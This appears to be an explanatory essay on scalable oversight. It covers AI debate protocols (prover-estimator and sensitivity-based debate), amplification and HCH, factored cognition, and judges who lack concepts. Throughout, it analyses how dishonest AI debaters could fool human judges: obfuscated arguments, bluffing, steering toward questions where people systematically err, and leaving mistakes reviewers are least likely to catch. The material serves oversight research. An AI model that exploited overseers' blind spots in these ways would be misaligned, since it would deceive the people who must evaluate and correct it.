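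Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave this case open. They expect the oracle to be flawed in practice, because people are fallible and developers usually train a model to imitate human judgements from a limited sample. They ask whether debate could still work if *O* answered some questions incorrectly. The errors might fall on any set of questions of limited size, or on a set chosen at random. The random version seems much easier because it excludes mistakes that share a common cause.

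### Flaws that neither debater can find

Another drawback of the 2023 protocol is that Alice has to write out her entire argument, down to steps that a human could judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) points out that for a large computer program, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works. Debate by repeated splitting takes less work because the debaters expand only the part in dispute. But it also allows obfuscated arguments, which Beth Barnes named in 2020 after they had come up in experiments. An obfuscated argument is a false argument split so that some step is wrong but neither debater can feasibly find which one.

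Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two random 300-digit primes. The Miller–Rabin test quickly shows that the number is not prime without revealing its factors, so both debaters know that Alice's claim is false. Alice divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims of each range that it contains no factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he would have to factor the number to find out which. RSA encryption is secure only if factoring such numbers is infeasible.

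In the game of counting primes up to 16, Bob could always follow the false half because he knew the true counts, but here he can only guess which half is false. The judge could settle any leaf claim with a single division, so the judge is not at fault. The judge also can't distrust all arguments of this form, because an honest Alice could defend a real prime in exactly the same way.

Prover-estimator debate changes Bob's task so that he no longer has to find the flaw. Each round has four steps.

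1. Alice, the prover, splits the current claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
3. Alice earns a reward if Bob's new probabilities are inconsistent with his earlier estimate for the whole claim and she has correctly said whether that estimate was too high or too low.
4. Alice picks one subclaim, and the next round begins with that.

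In the last round, the judge's verdict on the leaf claim replaces Bob's new probabilities. Suppose Bob gave the leaf claim a probability of 0.9 and the judge rules it false. If Alice said that Bob's probability was too high, she gains 0.9 and Bob loses 0.9. If she said it was too low, she loses 0.9.

Suppose Alice splits the search for factors into ten ranges and the smallest factor lies in one of them. Bob can say that exactly one of her ten claims is false and give each a 90% chance of being true, which is consistent with his view that the number is not prime. Alice doesn't know which range contains the factor either, so she will probably pick one where her claim is true. Bob's estimate for it is off by only 0.1, and after another round of the same kind the error is at most 0.01. Alice gains so little that making a false claim is no longer worthwhile.

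Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice cannot, on average, tell apart from the truth, using somewhat more computing power than she has. The extra power needed scales with the number of subclaims, *q*, as *q* × 2^(3*q*). This factor is about 1,500 for three subclaims and about ten billion for ten, so each claim has to be split into only a few subclaims. The proof constructs Bob's strategy using the true answers, which nobody has, so it shows that a suitable strategy exists, but training would still have to find it.

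### Stability and the corrected theorem

An honest Alice now has a harder task because Bob can attack a true claim by being slightly too doubtful about many subclaims at once. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require stability, which means that slight errors in the answers to subclaims do not change the conclusion. Formally, they replace the true answers with random ones, each wrong with probability at most ε. The split into subclaims is ρ-stable if the combined answer is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε, however the errors are arranged.

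If a claim is true only when all *q* of its subclaims are true, ρ equals *q*. Errors can occur so that exactly one subclaim fails each time, which makes the conclusion wrong every time even though each subclaim is wrong only one time in *q*. If the claim depends on a majority and two thirds of the subclaims are true, ρ is 4, however many subclaims there are.

An earlier version of the paper contained an error in its main theorem. According to the July 2026 revision, the error came from the definition of stability, and three of the paper's authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found and fixed it. They replaced the conditional probability that a subclaim is wrong given the answers to others with the marginal probability that each subclaim is wrong, taken by itself.

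A subclaim's marginal chance of being wrong can differ greatly from its chance of being wrong given the other subclaims. If exactly one of fifty subclaims is false and each is equally likely to be the false one, each has a 2% marginal chance of being wrong. But given that the other 49 are right, the fiftieth is certainly wrong. Alice can only challenge Bob's probability for one subclaim at a time, so the small marginal errors are the ones that have to be harmless.

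Under the corrected definition, Alice wins by being honest if she can find a stable argument whose subclaims she can all answer. If she is dishonest, Bob can hold down her average reward even when her argument is unstable or obfuscated. A true claim may still fail if it has no stable argument. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the judge may still reward the wrong debater in a particular debate.

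Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that stability is a natural requirement for human judgements, because we should distrust an argument that depends very precisely on many imprecise subclaims. This seems right for a review of scientific evidence, but less so for a contract in which one misplaced comma costs millions. The contract is free of errors only if every clause is, so an argument that checks it clause by clause is about as unstable as an argument can be. Mathematical proofs have the same structure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims formally, for a computer to check, and use prover-estimator debate for the rest. But a contract's meaning often depends on human judgement, which a formal proof cannot supply.

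### The cost of a sensitive argument

Bob's probabilities are complicated to work out, and his best strategy depends on Alice's. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the estimates with random sampling. In its protocol, Alice splits her claim and says which subclaims are true. If Bob shows that her conclusion depends too heavily on small errors, she loses. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, and the debate continues from there until a human judges a leaf claim.

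In their example, Alice claims that a majority of the published papers on a question support some statistical assumption. If she says that two thirds of the papers support it and the majority claim is false, she must have lied about at least a sixth of all the papers. If Bob picks one paper at random from her two thirds, his chance of finding a lie is at least 1/6 divided by 2/3, or 1/4. If she says that 50 of 99 papers support it, a single lie is enough to create her majority, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it.

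The table applies the same calculation to several claims about 99 papers. In each row, the claim is false and Alice tells as few lies as possible.

| Alice's claim | Fewest lies needed | Bob's chance of picking a lie | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 papers support it, so a majority does | 17 | 17 in 66, about 1/4 | about 4 |
| 55 papers support it, so a majority does | 6 | 6 in 55, about 1/9 | about 9 |
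| 50 papers support it, so a majority does | 1 | 1 in 50 | 50 |
| All 99 papers support it, without exception | 1 | 1 in 99 | 99 |

The last column gives the fractional block sensitivity, which equals the ρ in the corrected definition of stability. A block is a set of answers, and it is sensitive if reversing all of them would reverse the conclusion. Bob gives every subclaim a weight so that each sensitive block has a total weight of at least 1 and the sum of all the weights is as small as possible. That sum is ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, the subclaims she has lied about form a sensitive block, so Bob picks one of her lies with probability at least 1/ρ when he samples in proportion to the weights. With 66 supporting papers, any 17 of them form a sensitive block, so each gets a weight of 1/17 and ρ is 66/17.

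Over *d* levels of splitting, Bob's chance of following a lie at every level is at least 1/ρ^*d*. For five levels with ρ = 4, this is 1 in 1,024, so a few thousand repetitions would almost certainly catch Alice. By comparison, the full tree, with each claim split into 99 subclaims, has about 9.5 billion leaves. With ρ = 50, this lower bound falls to about 1 in 300 million. Unlike prover-estimator debate, this protocol works for each individual question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

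Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if human judgement remains a black box. They treat Bob and the judge as a single checker who sees Alice's whole tree of claims and may consult the oracle *m* times. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ and every leaf contains a different question, there is always another oracle that reverses the conclusion but is barely distinguishable from the original to the checker. To be right at least 90% of the time for both oracles, the checker needs *m* to be at least 0.8 × ρ^*d*. This is compatible with the constant number of human judgements in the 2023 paper, because the lower bound also includes Bob's own predictions of human replies.

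A protocol would need to use something about the structure of human judgement to get past this limit. IP = PSPACE shows how much that can achieve, but Li and colleagues find it implausible that such methods would work for people, since one would need to "read the code" of human judgement. They leave open whether a weaker departure from the black-box model could help.

### Random errors and shared blind spots

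The Lipschitz condition, robustness and stability all limit the effect of small departures from the oracle's answers. In the proofs, the debaters introduce these departures, for example through a slightly wrong prediction by Alice, a cautious estimate by Bob or a few false entries in a long list. At the leaves, the proofs take *O*'s answers as the truth and measure the debaters' errors against them. The conditions can also protect against mistakes in *O*, but only if those mistakes are small or few enough.

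Suppose raters judge that 66 of 99 papers are sound and support a conclusion. If their mistakes are independent and one in ten of the 66 is unsound, about 59 sound papers remain, which is still a clear majority. More raters can reduce these mistakes. If each of five raters independently misses a flaw a quarter of the time, a majority of them miss it only about one time in ten.

Suppose that 20 of the 66 papers use the same faulty statistical method and that no rater recognises the fault. Only 46 papers are then good, which is no longer a majority. Using five raters instead of one does not help, and neither does rephrasing the question. A wide enough margin would absorb the mistake, but nobody can tell how wide it needs to be without knowing how common the unrecognised fault is. The debate does not reveal the problem, because a debater who correctly predicts the raters' judgements would report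 that all 66 papers are sound.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, raise a similar problem for AI systems that carry out safety research. They argue that such research contains many tasks without clear criteria, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They think existing protocols such as debate may fail on these tasks because they have no good way to combine correlated evidence. A simple example is counting 20 papers that share a fault as 20 separate pieces of support.

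### Good human input as an assumption

UK AISI describes scalable oversight, which aims to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, as reducing hard problems to easier ones "where human judgment can be relied upon". In their safety case, Buhl and colleagues make this reliability an explicit assumption called "good human input". It requires human judgements, or a model's simulation of them, to reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that reach the judge.

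Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out during training, so they focus on systematic error, for example from arguments that exploit people's biases or emotions. They divide the assumption into two parts. The humans' judgements must have limited systematic error compared with reality, and the simulation must have limited systematic error compared with the humans. They consider the second part easier to support because the simulating model does not need to be more capable than a person, and developers could test whether it can deceive them.

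The evidence for the first part would come from trial debates. In mathematics, researchers can compare human verdicts with known answers, but good results there may not carry over to fields without known answers. In those fields, researchers can check for known biases but may miss unidentified ones. Buhl and colleagues also don't know how low the systematic error would have to be. Their setting is favourable because the system works on AI research and receives no questions that involve value judgements, but they still expect good human input to be one of the most challenging parts of the case. They suggest giving judges better tools, choosing better judges, and letting debaters block claims on which people are likely to be systematically wrong.

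Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias*, an experimental study, that human evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors in oversight protocols.

### A protocol for errors in unknown places

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, tries to build some tolerance for systematic error into debate. He proposes assuming that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. This is weaker than requiring the ideal process to give safe answers whatever mistakes people make, which is demanding because the process would have to avoid every question on which people are systematically wrong.

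Alice argues that a claim is true, and Bob tries to refute it. Before the debate, Bob chooses a rule that marks at most a fraction ε of all possible questions as unreliable. Whenever the debate puts a marked question to a human, Bob may replace the human's answer with any answer he likes. If ε is 1% and there are a million possible questions, he can overrule people on 10,000 of them. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that holds up whichever questions Bob marks and however he answers them. Such an argument also holds up against people's real mistakes, provided they affect at most a fraction ε of the questions.

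Bob's rule covers too many questions to write down. Irving proposes saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate starts and asking Cliff about each question as it comes up. The developers reset Cliff for each question to keep his answers consistent, and they test him on random questions to make sure he doesn't reject too many. Cliff would have to think through a great deal in advance, which Irving acknowledges could be very hard. Irving also does not know how well the guarantee would hold for debaters with limited computing power.

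A more basic difficulty is that ε could be the fraction of errors on the questions people normally encounter, or on the questions that trained debaters bring to the judge. Debaters trained to win might steer towards strange questions that hardly ever arise elsewhere, and people could get nearly all of those wrong. People who answer 99% of ordinary questions correctly could then be wrong most of the time as judges. Irving concludes that a low error rate on ordinary questions is not enough for safety.

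Bowkis and colleagues expect something similar in automated research, where training AI agents to produce work that reviewers accept will tend to leave the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch. They also expect some AI-generated solutions to rest on arguments that humans cannot evaluate. If so, human judges will err on a larger share of the questions that reach them than they would on an ordinary sample.

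Developers could avoid the mismatch by measuring errors on the questions that debaters actually ask, which they can observe. They would still have to assume that people answer nearly all of these questions correctly. Wei Dai, commenting on Irving's post, asked how anyone could choose ε by experiment when many of the questions have no known answers.

He also gave an example in which the rule seems too strict. Suppose the oracle can tell whether any computer program will eventually stop, and Alice makes a claim about one program. The questions relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs, so Bob can overrule them all if he may choose his rule after hearing the claim. Alice then loses unless she can prove the claim without the oracle. The same could happen in any narrow field of human knowledge, where a small overall ε is enough to cover every relevant question.

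Irving replied that one can sometimes estimate ε by paying for better answers from teams of experts with more time and comparing them with the usual answers. This would reveal mistakes that come from haste or lack of training, but not mistakes that the experts share. Otherwise, he would raise ε until the system stopped making progress on its task and then lower it slightly. He called this option "not amazing". Because it sets ε according to whether the system makes progress, it provides no evidence that people's actual error rate is below ε.

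## Amplification and questions the human cannot split

In debate, the human only judges, while the debaters choose which claims to raise and where to look for a mistake. In amplification, the human also chooses the questions, and overlooking one can make the answer wrong before there is anything to judge.

### The training loop

Christiano and colleagues call the human expert *H* and the model in training *X*. They write Amplifyᴴ(*X*) for *H* answering a question with the help of copies of *X*. As in debate, a second model, here called *H*′, learns to stand in for the human. Four processes run at the same time.

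1. *H* takes a question, asks *X* a subquestion, reads the reply, asks another, and gives an answer after a fixed number of subquestions. The developers record every decision *H* makes.
2. *H*′ trains on these records and learns to predict *H*'s subquestions and final answers.
3. *H*′ takes *H*'s place and works through many more questions with *X*.
4. *X* trains on the resulting pairs of questions and answers.

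*H*′ needs far fewer examples than *X* would need to learn the whole task from an expert, because *H*′ only has to learn to split questions and combine the replies. The question-answer pairs that *X* trains on leave out the intermediate steps, so *X* may use other methods to reach the answer, including what Christiano and colleagues call "heuristics that treat the problem holistically".

*H* also supplies the goal. One of their examples is a choice between two designs for a public transport system, where it would take ten years to get data on how each worked out. *H* might ask which design is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. The question about cost splits further into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. To combine the answers, *H* has to decide how much money a shorter journey is worth, and *X* learns this value judgement along with the facts.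 No other part of the training defines what makes one transport system better than another.

### A tree of people consulting copies of themselves

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses Amp(*M*) to mean a human answering questions with access to a model *M*, and defines imitative amplification as repeatedly training *M* to imitate Amp(*M*). If the imitation were perfect, the first round would produce a model that answers as the human would alone. The second would produce a model that answers as the human would with help from the first model. Each round adds another level of people. If everyone asks two subquestions, a tree with twenty levels below the top contains about two million people.

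The idealised tree is called HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". Beth Barnes described it on the podcast AXRP (2021) as one model of a good answer, namely what a human would say with more thought and resources. Nobody expects to build the tree, but it serves as a standard for amplification, much as optimal play does for debate.

HCH answers a question correctly if every branch of the tree ends and three conditions hold throughout.

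- **Leaf answers.** *H* correctly answers every question that *H* does not split. These answers are the leaf claims.
- **Sufficient decomposition.** When *H* splits a question, the true answers to the subquestions settle it.
- **Combination step.** Given those true answers, *H* draws the right conclusion.

The proof is an induction from the bottom of the tree. The leaf answers are right, so the answers one level up are right too, and so on to the top. The prime-counting debate met the second condition because its rules always split a range into halves, and it met the third through addition. In amplification, *H* has to find a suitable split for each new question.

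### One missing concept, three ways to fail

Suppose a patient has tested positive twice for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Each test detects 99% of cases and gives a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. How likely is it that the patient is ill?

A human who doesn't know about base rates, meaning how common the disease is, may split the question badly by asking only how often the test detects the disease and how often it gives a false alarm. Both answers are true, but they aren't enough to answer the original question, because they would be the same if half the population had the disease.

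Even if the human asks how common the disease is, they can still combine the answers incorrectly. Among a million people, 100 have the disease and 99 of them test positive, but so do about 10,000 healthy people. The chance of illness after one positive test is therefore only about 1%. Someone who has all these facts but doesn't see how a base rate enters the calculation may answer 99%. Irving and colleagues mention probabilistic reasoning as machinery that a judge may have to understand before arguments can combine evidence correctly. They add that more complex arguments might depend on machinery that no one alive today is familiar with.

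After the second positive test, the answer depends on the leaf claim that the two tests make their mistakes independently. If they do, the chance of illness rises to about 50%. If the second test always repeats the mistakes of the first, the chance stays at 1%. A human without the statistical concept of independence might decide that the tests are independent because different laboratories ran them, but both laboratories may use a chemical that reacts to the same harmless antibody.

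The human could ask *X*, "What else should I be asking?" Christiano and colleagues expect that a sophisticated *X* could eventually help find useful subquestions. But in the idealised tree, the suggestion comes from more copies of the same person, so it helps only if some arrangement of those copies can arrive at the missing concept. A model that had learned the concept elsewhere, such as from a statistics textbook, could suggest asking about the base rate, but the human would still have to see why the reply matters.

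### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the training loop on five algorithmic tasks. In each one, *X* received a set of facts, such as the connections in a network, and answered questions about them. A hand-written program replaced the human.

| Task | Question | How the program splits it | Uses of the program in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after up to 63 repetitions of the same shuffle? | Find where it is after half the repetitions, then apply the other half | 7,000 |
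| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined in terms of earlier ones? | Look up its definition, evaluate the variables in it and look up the result | 6,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group containing this point? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one and ask for its group's label | 20,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all binary strings that fit a pattern with blanks? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
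| Shortest path | How far is it from one point in a network to another? | Find the first point on the route, ask for the distance from there and add one | 24,000 |

*X* learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained directly on the true answers, though each question took about twice as much computation. The comparison model needed tens of millions of true answers, while amplification needed the program's decisions on only thousands or tens of thousands of questions. The experiments showed that the loop can be stable without an outside measure of success, and that learning to split problems can take far fewer examples than learning to solve them from an expert.

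But all three conditions of the induction held by construction. The program got facts, such as the effect of a single shuffle, from a source that was always right. The researchers also knew an algorithm for each task, so they could write down a sufficient split and a correct way to combine the replies. Christiano and colleagues state that the experiments "don't shed any light" on whether humans can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

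In the shortest-path task, a program can make progress without knowing a good split in advance. To find the first point on a route, it takes a suggestion from *X*, compares it with another, which is sometimes a randomly chosen neighbour, and keeps the one closer to the destination. *X*'s early suggestions are useless, but repeated comparisons improve them. Trial and error replaces some of the insight needed to choose a split, although the programmers still had to know to compare distances.

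Christiano and colleagues defend using amplification for real tasks by arguing that the split need not be efficient. If ten copies of *X* together do 10% better than one, *X* can still learn from them. This requires much less than three conditions holding at every node, but the combined answer must actually be better. A human who ignores base rates could feel much better informed after learning the test's detection rate and still give an answer that is wrong by a factor of a hundred.

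### Finding the question and judging the answer

Irving and colleagues compare debate and amplification by dividing amplification into three modules. A Questioner produces subquestions, an Answerer answers them, and a Checker combines the answers. The Checker does much the same job as the judge in a debate. The Questioner, however, learns from subquestions that humans wrote, while a debater learns by trying to beat an opponent. Debate can therefore work even if humans cannot find a revealing subquestion themselves, for example because there are too many possibly relevant ones to search. Amplification would gain the same advantage if its Questioner were trained as the Answerer's opponent.

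In the medical example, Alice might argue after the first test that the patient is 99% likely to be ill. Bob can reply that only one person in 10,000 has the disease. The human no longer has to think of asking how common the disease is, but still has to see that this fact changes the answer. Bob can help by counting through a million people in small steps, but the human has to be able to verify whichever step Alice disputes. If the remaining disagreement is about whether the tests' errors are independent, the human must settle that too.

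Factored cognition is the assumption that people can solve hard problems by splitting them into small pieces. Rohin Shah distinguished two versions of this assumption in a comment on Abram Demski's essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*.

- **Strong version:** for any question, a human can either answer it correctly or split it into subquestions and combine their answers into the right one.
- **Weak version:** for any question with a correct answer, there is a tree of splits that supports this answer. A human can verify the answer at every leaf and can verify each larger answer, given the answers below it. The human also never accepts a wrong answer when the answers below it are correct.

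The strong version requires the human to find the tree, while the weak version only requires the human to check it. According to Shah, amplification and the use of HCH as a standard both rely on the strong version. Debate relies on the weak version, but it also needs debaters who can find the whole tree.

| Task | In amplification | In debate |
|---|---|---|
| Find a split that settles the question | Human | Debaters |
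| Draw the conclusion from the smaller answers | Human | Debaters propose it, human verifies it |
| Settle the leaf claims | Human | Human |

The weak version still makes a claim about every question that has a correct answer. Demski compared it to saying that all problems are in PSPACE, and wondered whether Shah meant it as a definition of "correct answer". If so, the claim is true by definition, but nobody knows which questions it covers. It excludes any question for which every possible tree contains a leaf claim that the human cannot verify, even if experts agree on the answer.

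### Debate without the tree

In his essay, Demski tries to justify debate without assuming that such trees exist. He starts from Stuart Armstrong's "no indescribable hellworld" hypothesis, which holds that if an outcome is terrible by a person's own values, there is always some way to explain to that person why. Demski calls an explanation that defeats a proposal a defeater. He then assumes that bad arguments also have defeaters, including bad arguments offered as defeaters.

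In his version of debate, the human judges each statement as it arrives, assuming nobody will refute it. A debater gains one point for an apparently decisive refutation, and the debater who was refuted loses two. Either can concede at any time.

The unequal scores are meant to discourage bluffing by a debater who has run out of honest replies. A convincing bluff earns one point immediately and costs *c* points if the opponent refutes it. Suppose the opponent always can, unless the debate happens to stop first, which it does with probability *p*. The expected gain from bluffing is then

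1 − (1 − *p*) × *c*.

If *c* is 1, this equals *p*, so bluffing always gains a little. If *c* is 2, it equals 2*p* − 1, which is a loss whenever *p* is below one half.

In Irving and colleagues' theory, extra rounds let a limited but accurate judge decide harder problems, whereas Demski uses them to correct a judge who makes mistakes. In his example, a person choosing a delivery route approves any route the AI describes as "democratic" without checking its length, but sees the mistake once another debater explains it. Using debate this way gives up some of its power, because Demski's argument supports reaching only NP, not PSPACE.

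Shah replied that dishonest debaters might always find a convincing refutation of an honest argument. Every statement would then have a convincing refutation, so nothing in the game would distinguish honest debaters from dishonest ones, and no scoring rule could make honesty the only stable outcome. Demski agreed, but hoped that honest refutations would be easier to find during training. He also conceded that he had given little argument for his unequal scores.

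Demski's proposal doesn't need a tree of verifiable steps, but it does need a human who recognises a flaw once somebody has explained it. Someone with no concept of statistical independence can be told that the two tests share a source of error and still see no reason to change their mind. The flaw is indescribable to that person unless a longer explanation would help them recognise it.

### A reader with fifteen minutes

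Like the human-judgement oracle, a person in the HCH tree answers one question and remembers nothing afterwards, so they cannot build up the months of practice usually needed to learn a concept such as independence. The forum post *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* asks whether anyone could solve a mathematics problem from a textbook in fifteen minutes, with helpers who also have fifteen minutes each and do not understand the material.

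The post distinguishes two kinds of overseer, its word for the human in the tree. A high-bandwidth overseer spends between fifteen minutes and a day on a question and can read as much of the material as time allows. A low-bandwidth overseer may read only messages from a fixed, finite set and must pass on anything else unread. A table listing the reply to every possible message could replace this second kind of overseer. Christiano had guessed that a set of 10⁸ messages would probably be safe and that one of 10³⁰ would probably not be. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10⁸ two-word phrases.

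The limit is this severe for security reasons. A message might manipulate the person who reads it, perhaps through a misleading philosophical argument or a threat, and that person could then pass it on to other copies. If the set of possible messages is small enough, the developers could check it in advance.

The restriction also prevents people from using knowledge that they cannot put into words. The post credits this objection to Wei Dai, who pointed out that people use implicit knowledge when they see a whole task, and that some of it cannot be broken into pieces. For example, someone who sees only a few words of a text at a time will translate it worse. Christiano accepts the loss in such cases and suggests that the overseer could instead work out how to use information from human translators safely.

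Christiano also replied with the example of a game he had played three times, in which two debaters tried to convince a judge of what was in a picture the judge could not see. One debater might say that the picture shows a cat because it has pointy ears, then that two lines meeting at 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background. If the debaters still disagreed at the end, the judge could look at a single pixel. Christiano believed the honest debater could win quite easily, and that amplification could follow the same tree of claims in reverse, from the pixels up to the cat.

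The game suggests that people can afterwards write out some of what they normally recognise at a glance. But these debaters already knew what a cat looks like, and the argument ended with the colour of a pixel, which anyone can see. Somebody without the concept of a cat would have no reason to ask about pointy ears. So the game is better evidence about knowledge people have but cannot easily express than about concepts they lack.

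Another reply is that *X* retains what it learns from one question to the next. It trains on answers to many related questions, so it could form a concept that no single person in the tree has. This answers part of the learning objection, because the long practice can happen in the model. However, *X* is trained to match the answers that the people in the tree assemble. If a new concept led *X* to better answers than theirs, training would count the difference as an error.

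Giving each person less to read helps with security, but learning requires giving them more. According to the post, if splitting tasks fails with a high-bandwidth overseer, it will also fail with a low-bandwidth one. If it succeeds with a high-bandwidth overseer, people might be able to split the resulting pieces further.

### Splitting real work

Christiano and colleagues find it encouraging that human organisations often achieve much more than their members could alone. They expect copies of *X* to have an easier time than employees, because the copies can work one after another on tasks that do not divide into parallel parts, and they have no conflicting interests to manage.

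Organisations split work most successfully where the parts fit together in a simple, fixed way, as on an assembly line. Design work is harder to divide. Ten engineers developing one product have to keep explaining things to each other, because the best fix for a fault in one part may be to change another, and only someone who understands both will notice. A hundred engineers with a tenth of the time each would probably do worse. HCH's size creates a further problem, because when an enormous number of people pass messages up a tree, the most persuasive messages may travel furthest, whether or not they are true.

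Developers need to design a good way for identical copies to work together only once, however many copies will use it, while a company has to teach its way of working to each new employee. This might allow much more careful coordination than any real organisation could manage. It would help people pass on what they know, but would not help them notice a question they had failed to ask.

*Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* treats experiments by the research organisation Ought as a test of whether high-bandwidth splitting can solve difficult problems. In one of them, a relay, programmers worked on mathematical puzzles for ten minutes each, each continuing where the last had stopped. The results were discouraging, but ten minutes leaves little time after reading the problem and catching up with other people's work, and a chain of different people is a harder case than a tree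 of copies that have practised a shared method. The relay mainly tested whether people can hand over half-finished thinking. It provides less evidence about a puzzle that depends on an idea none of the participants has.

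## What it means for a judge to lack a concept

Three people may all say they can't tell whether a thousand-page contract is safe to sign. The first has had five minutes with it, the second has never seen it, and the third has read every page but knows no law. Only the third lacks a concept. Debate can greatly help the first, who lacks time, and its proofs are about judges in that position.

### Time, information and concepts

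We can separate these cases by holding the judge's abilities fixed. These include the words the judge understands, the inferences they can check and the things they can recognise. Let *T* be the time available and *t* the time the judge would need to settle a claim with these abilities alone, given every relevant observation.

- **Time limit:** *t* is finite but longer than *T*.
- **Conceptual limit:** no *t* is long enough, because the judge lacks a concept needed to tell whether the claim is true.

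The phrase "given every relevant observation" rules out missing facts, which are a separate problem. Holding the judge's abilities fixed also matters, because someone who knows no law could go to law school. If time spent learning counted, nearly every conceptual limit would become a time limit. The human-judgement oracle in the formal papers never learns, so its abilities are fixed.

A judge has a concept to the extent that they can tell when it applies and see what follows when it does. Being able to recite a definition isn't enough for this, and it isn't always necessary, since most people can recognise a cat but few could define one.

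Irving and colleagues mention the same three gaps when they propose experiments in which human experts debate before a judge. The experts could have much more time, more information or more expertise than the judge. The table divides these gaps further.

| What stands in the judge's way | Example | Can added statements repair it? |
|---|---|---|
| An argument too long to read | The total of a ledger with 10,000 entries | Yes, by narrowing the dispute to one entry |
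| A missing fact | How a hidden coin landed | Yes, if a debater can show the coin |
| An unfamiliar word with a definition in known terms | Whether 15 is a semiprime | Yes, by giving the definition |
| A concept learnable only with training | Whether a study of coffee and exam marks should adjust for sleep | Sometimes, if the debate can teach the concept |
| A skill its holder cannot put into words | Whether a shadow on an X-ray is a tumour | No, though statements can report how often the holder has been right |
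| A concept the judge could never acquire | None that anyone could explain to the judge | No |

The proofs work best for the ledger case. The judge could add up the entries unaided in a few days, and fourteen rounds of halving reduce the dispute to a single entry.

Irving and colleagues point out that nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the debaters can never reveal it. If they can reveal it, one look settles the question, provided they can't fake what they show. In a debate about an enormous photograph of the sky, for example, the debaters may choose which small region to reveal but must not be able to alter it.

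A semiprime is the product of two prime numbers. Given that definition, a judge who can multiply and test for primes can tell that 15 is a semiprime, because the word is only a new name for something made of familiar ideas. But the judge needs the right definition. If Alice says that a semiprime is any odd number that isn't prime, 27 becomes a semiprime, and a judge who has never met the word can't tell that she is wrong. Either the debaters have to agree on the definition or the judge needs a dictionary.

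Training matters when a definition is easy to read but hard to apply. Suppose researchers compare the exam marks of students who drink different amounts of coffee, and adjust for how long each student slept. The adjustment is needed if tired students drink more coffee, because lack of sleep may lower their marks by itself. But if coffee keeps students awake, the adjustment hides part of the harm coffee does. A judge can follow this explanation and still miss the same problem in the next study, where the variable is stress or exercise. Statisticians learn to spot it by working through many examples.

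Debaters could offer the judge such examples. This might work, given enough time to practise, but each debater would choose examples that favoured their own side. Teaching the judge this way would also change the judge, whereas the proofs assume a fixed judge and show that the debaters can find a step this judge can check. They don't cover a debate that succeeds by giving the judge new abilities.

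The X-ray example is harder still, because an experienced radiologist may see a tumour in a shadow without being able to say what revealed it. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano distinguish two broad ways of knowing something: reasoning step by step and generalising from data. Debate focuses on checking the first. Barnes and Christiano note that experts may trust a concept because of experience and an intuitive sense of how to use it, rather than an argument from simpler principles. They also believe that experts can justifiably be 90% confident in far more claims than they could support, in reasonable time, with a written argument whose steps a layperson could verify.

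The line between what people can and can't put into words is not sharp. Like the players in Christiano's game about the picture of a cat, a radiologist might realize on reflection that the edge of the shadow mattered. But if the radiologist can think of nothing more, an honest debater can add only that the radiologist is usually right.

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in choosing physics questions for trial debates. They tried a question about the odd behaviour of a slinky. Videos showed what it did, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could easily find a convincing explanation of why. They dropped questions of this type because they did not expect debate to work when a debater could only say that observation supported the answer.

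Nobody can give a worked example of a concept that people could never acquire, because explaining it successfully would show that they could. We can only imagine such a gap from the position of someone who has the concept, for example by picturing a chimpanzee judging a debate about mortgages. Irving and colleagues allow that human judges may face something similar when an argument depends on a way of reasoning that is new to people. A debater would first have to convince the judge that the reasoning is sound, which they write "might prove to be impossible". Some dispute that people have any such permanent gaps, arguing that enough small steps can convey any concept.

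### A proof about free functors

Mathematics might seem the best place to judge a debate without understanding its subject. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof that is thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never seen. Alice says the proof is wrong and the first mistake is Lemma 23.8, on page 1729. Bob replies that this lemma follows trivially from an earlier theorem and a definition. Since the judge doesn't know what most of the words mean, the debaters narrow the dispute to a single inference. It might come from category theory, the study of mathematical structures through the relations between them:

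1. The free functor that turns sets into groups is left adjoint to a forgetful functor.
2. Forgetful functors are unique.
3. Left adjoints are unique.
4. There is therefore only one free functor that turns sets into groups.

A group is a set with an operation, such as addition, that can always be undone. A forgetful functor discards the group's operation and leaves only the set. The free functor goes the other way, building a group from a set and imposing only the equations that every group must satisfy. The free functor is called the "left adjoint" of the forgetful functor.

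The judge needs none of this to check line 4, because the inference still holds when nonsense words replace the terms. If a blick is the tove of a wug, there is only one wug, and it has only one tove, then there is only one blick. Alice and Bob both accept lines 1 to 3, but Alice says that line 4 is false. The judge can see that she is wrong and rule for Bob. Alice can't switch to rejecting line 3, and then some statement on which line 3 depends, because she accepted everything before line 4 when she said the first flaw was there.

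The judge has confirmed that the inference is valid, meaning that its conclusion must be true if its premises are. But a valid inference can have false premises. For example, "metals sink in water" and "sodium is a metal" together imply that sodium sinks in water, but sodium floats. The judge has to know something about metals to reject that conclusion.

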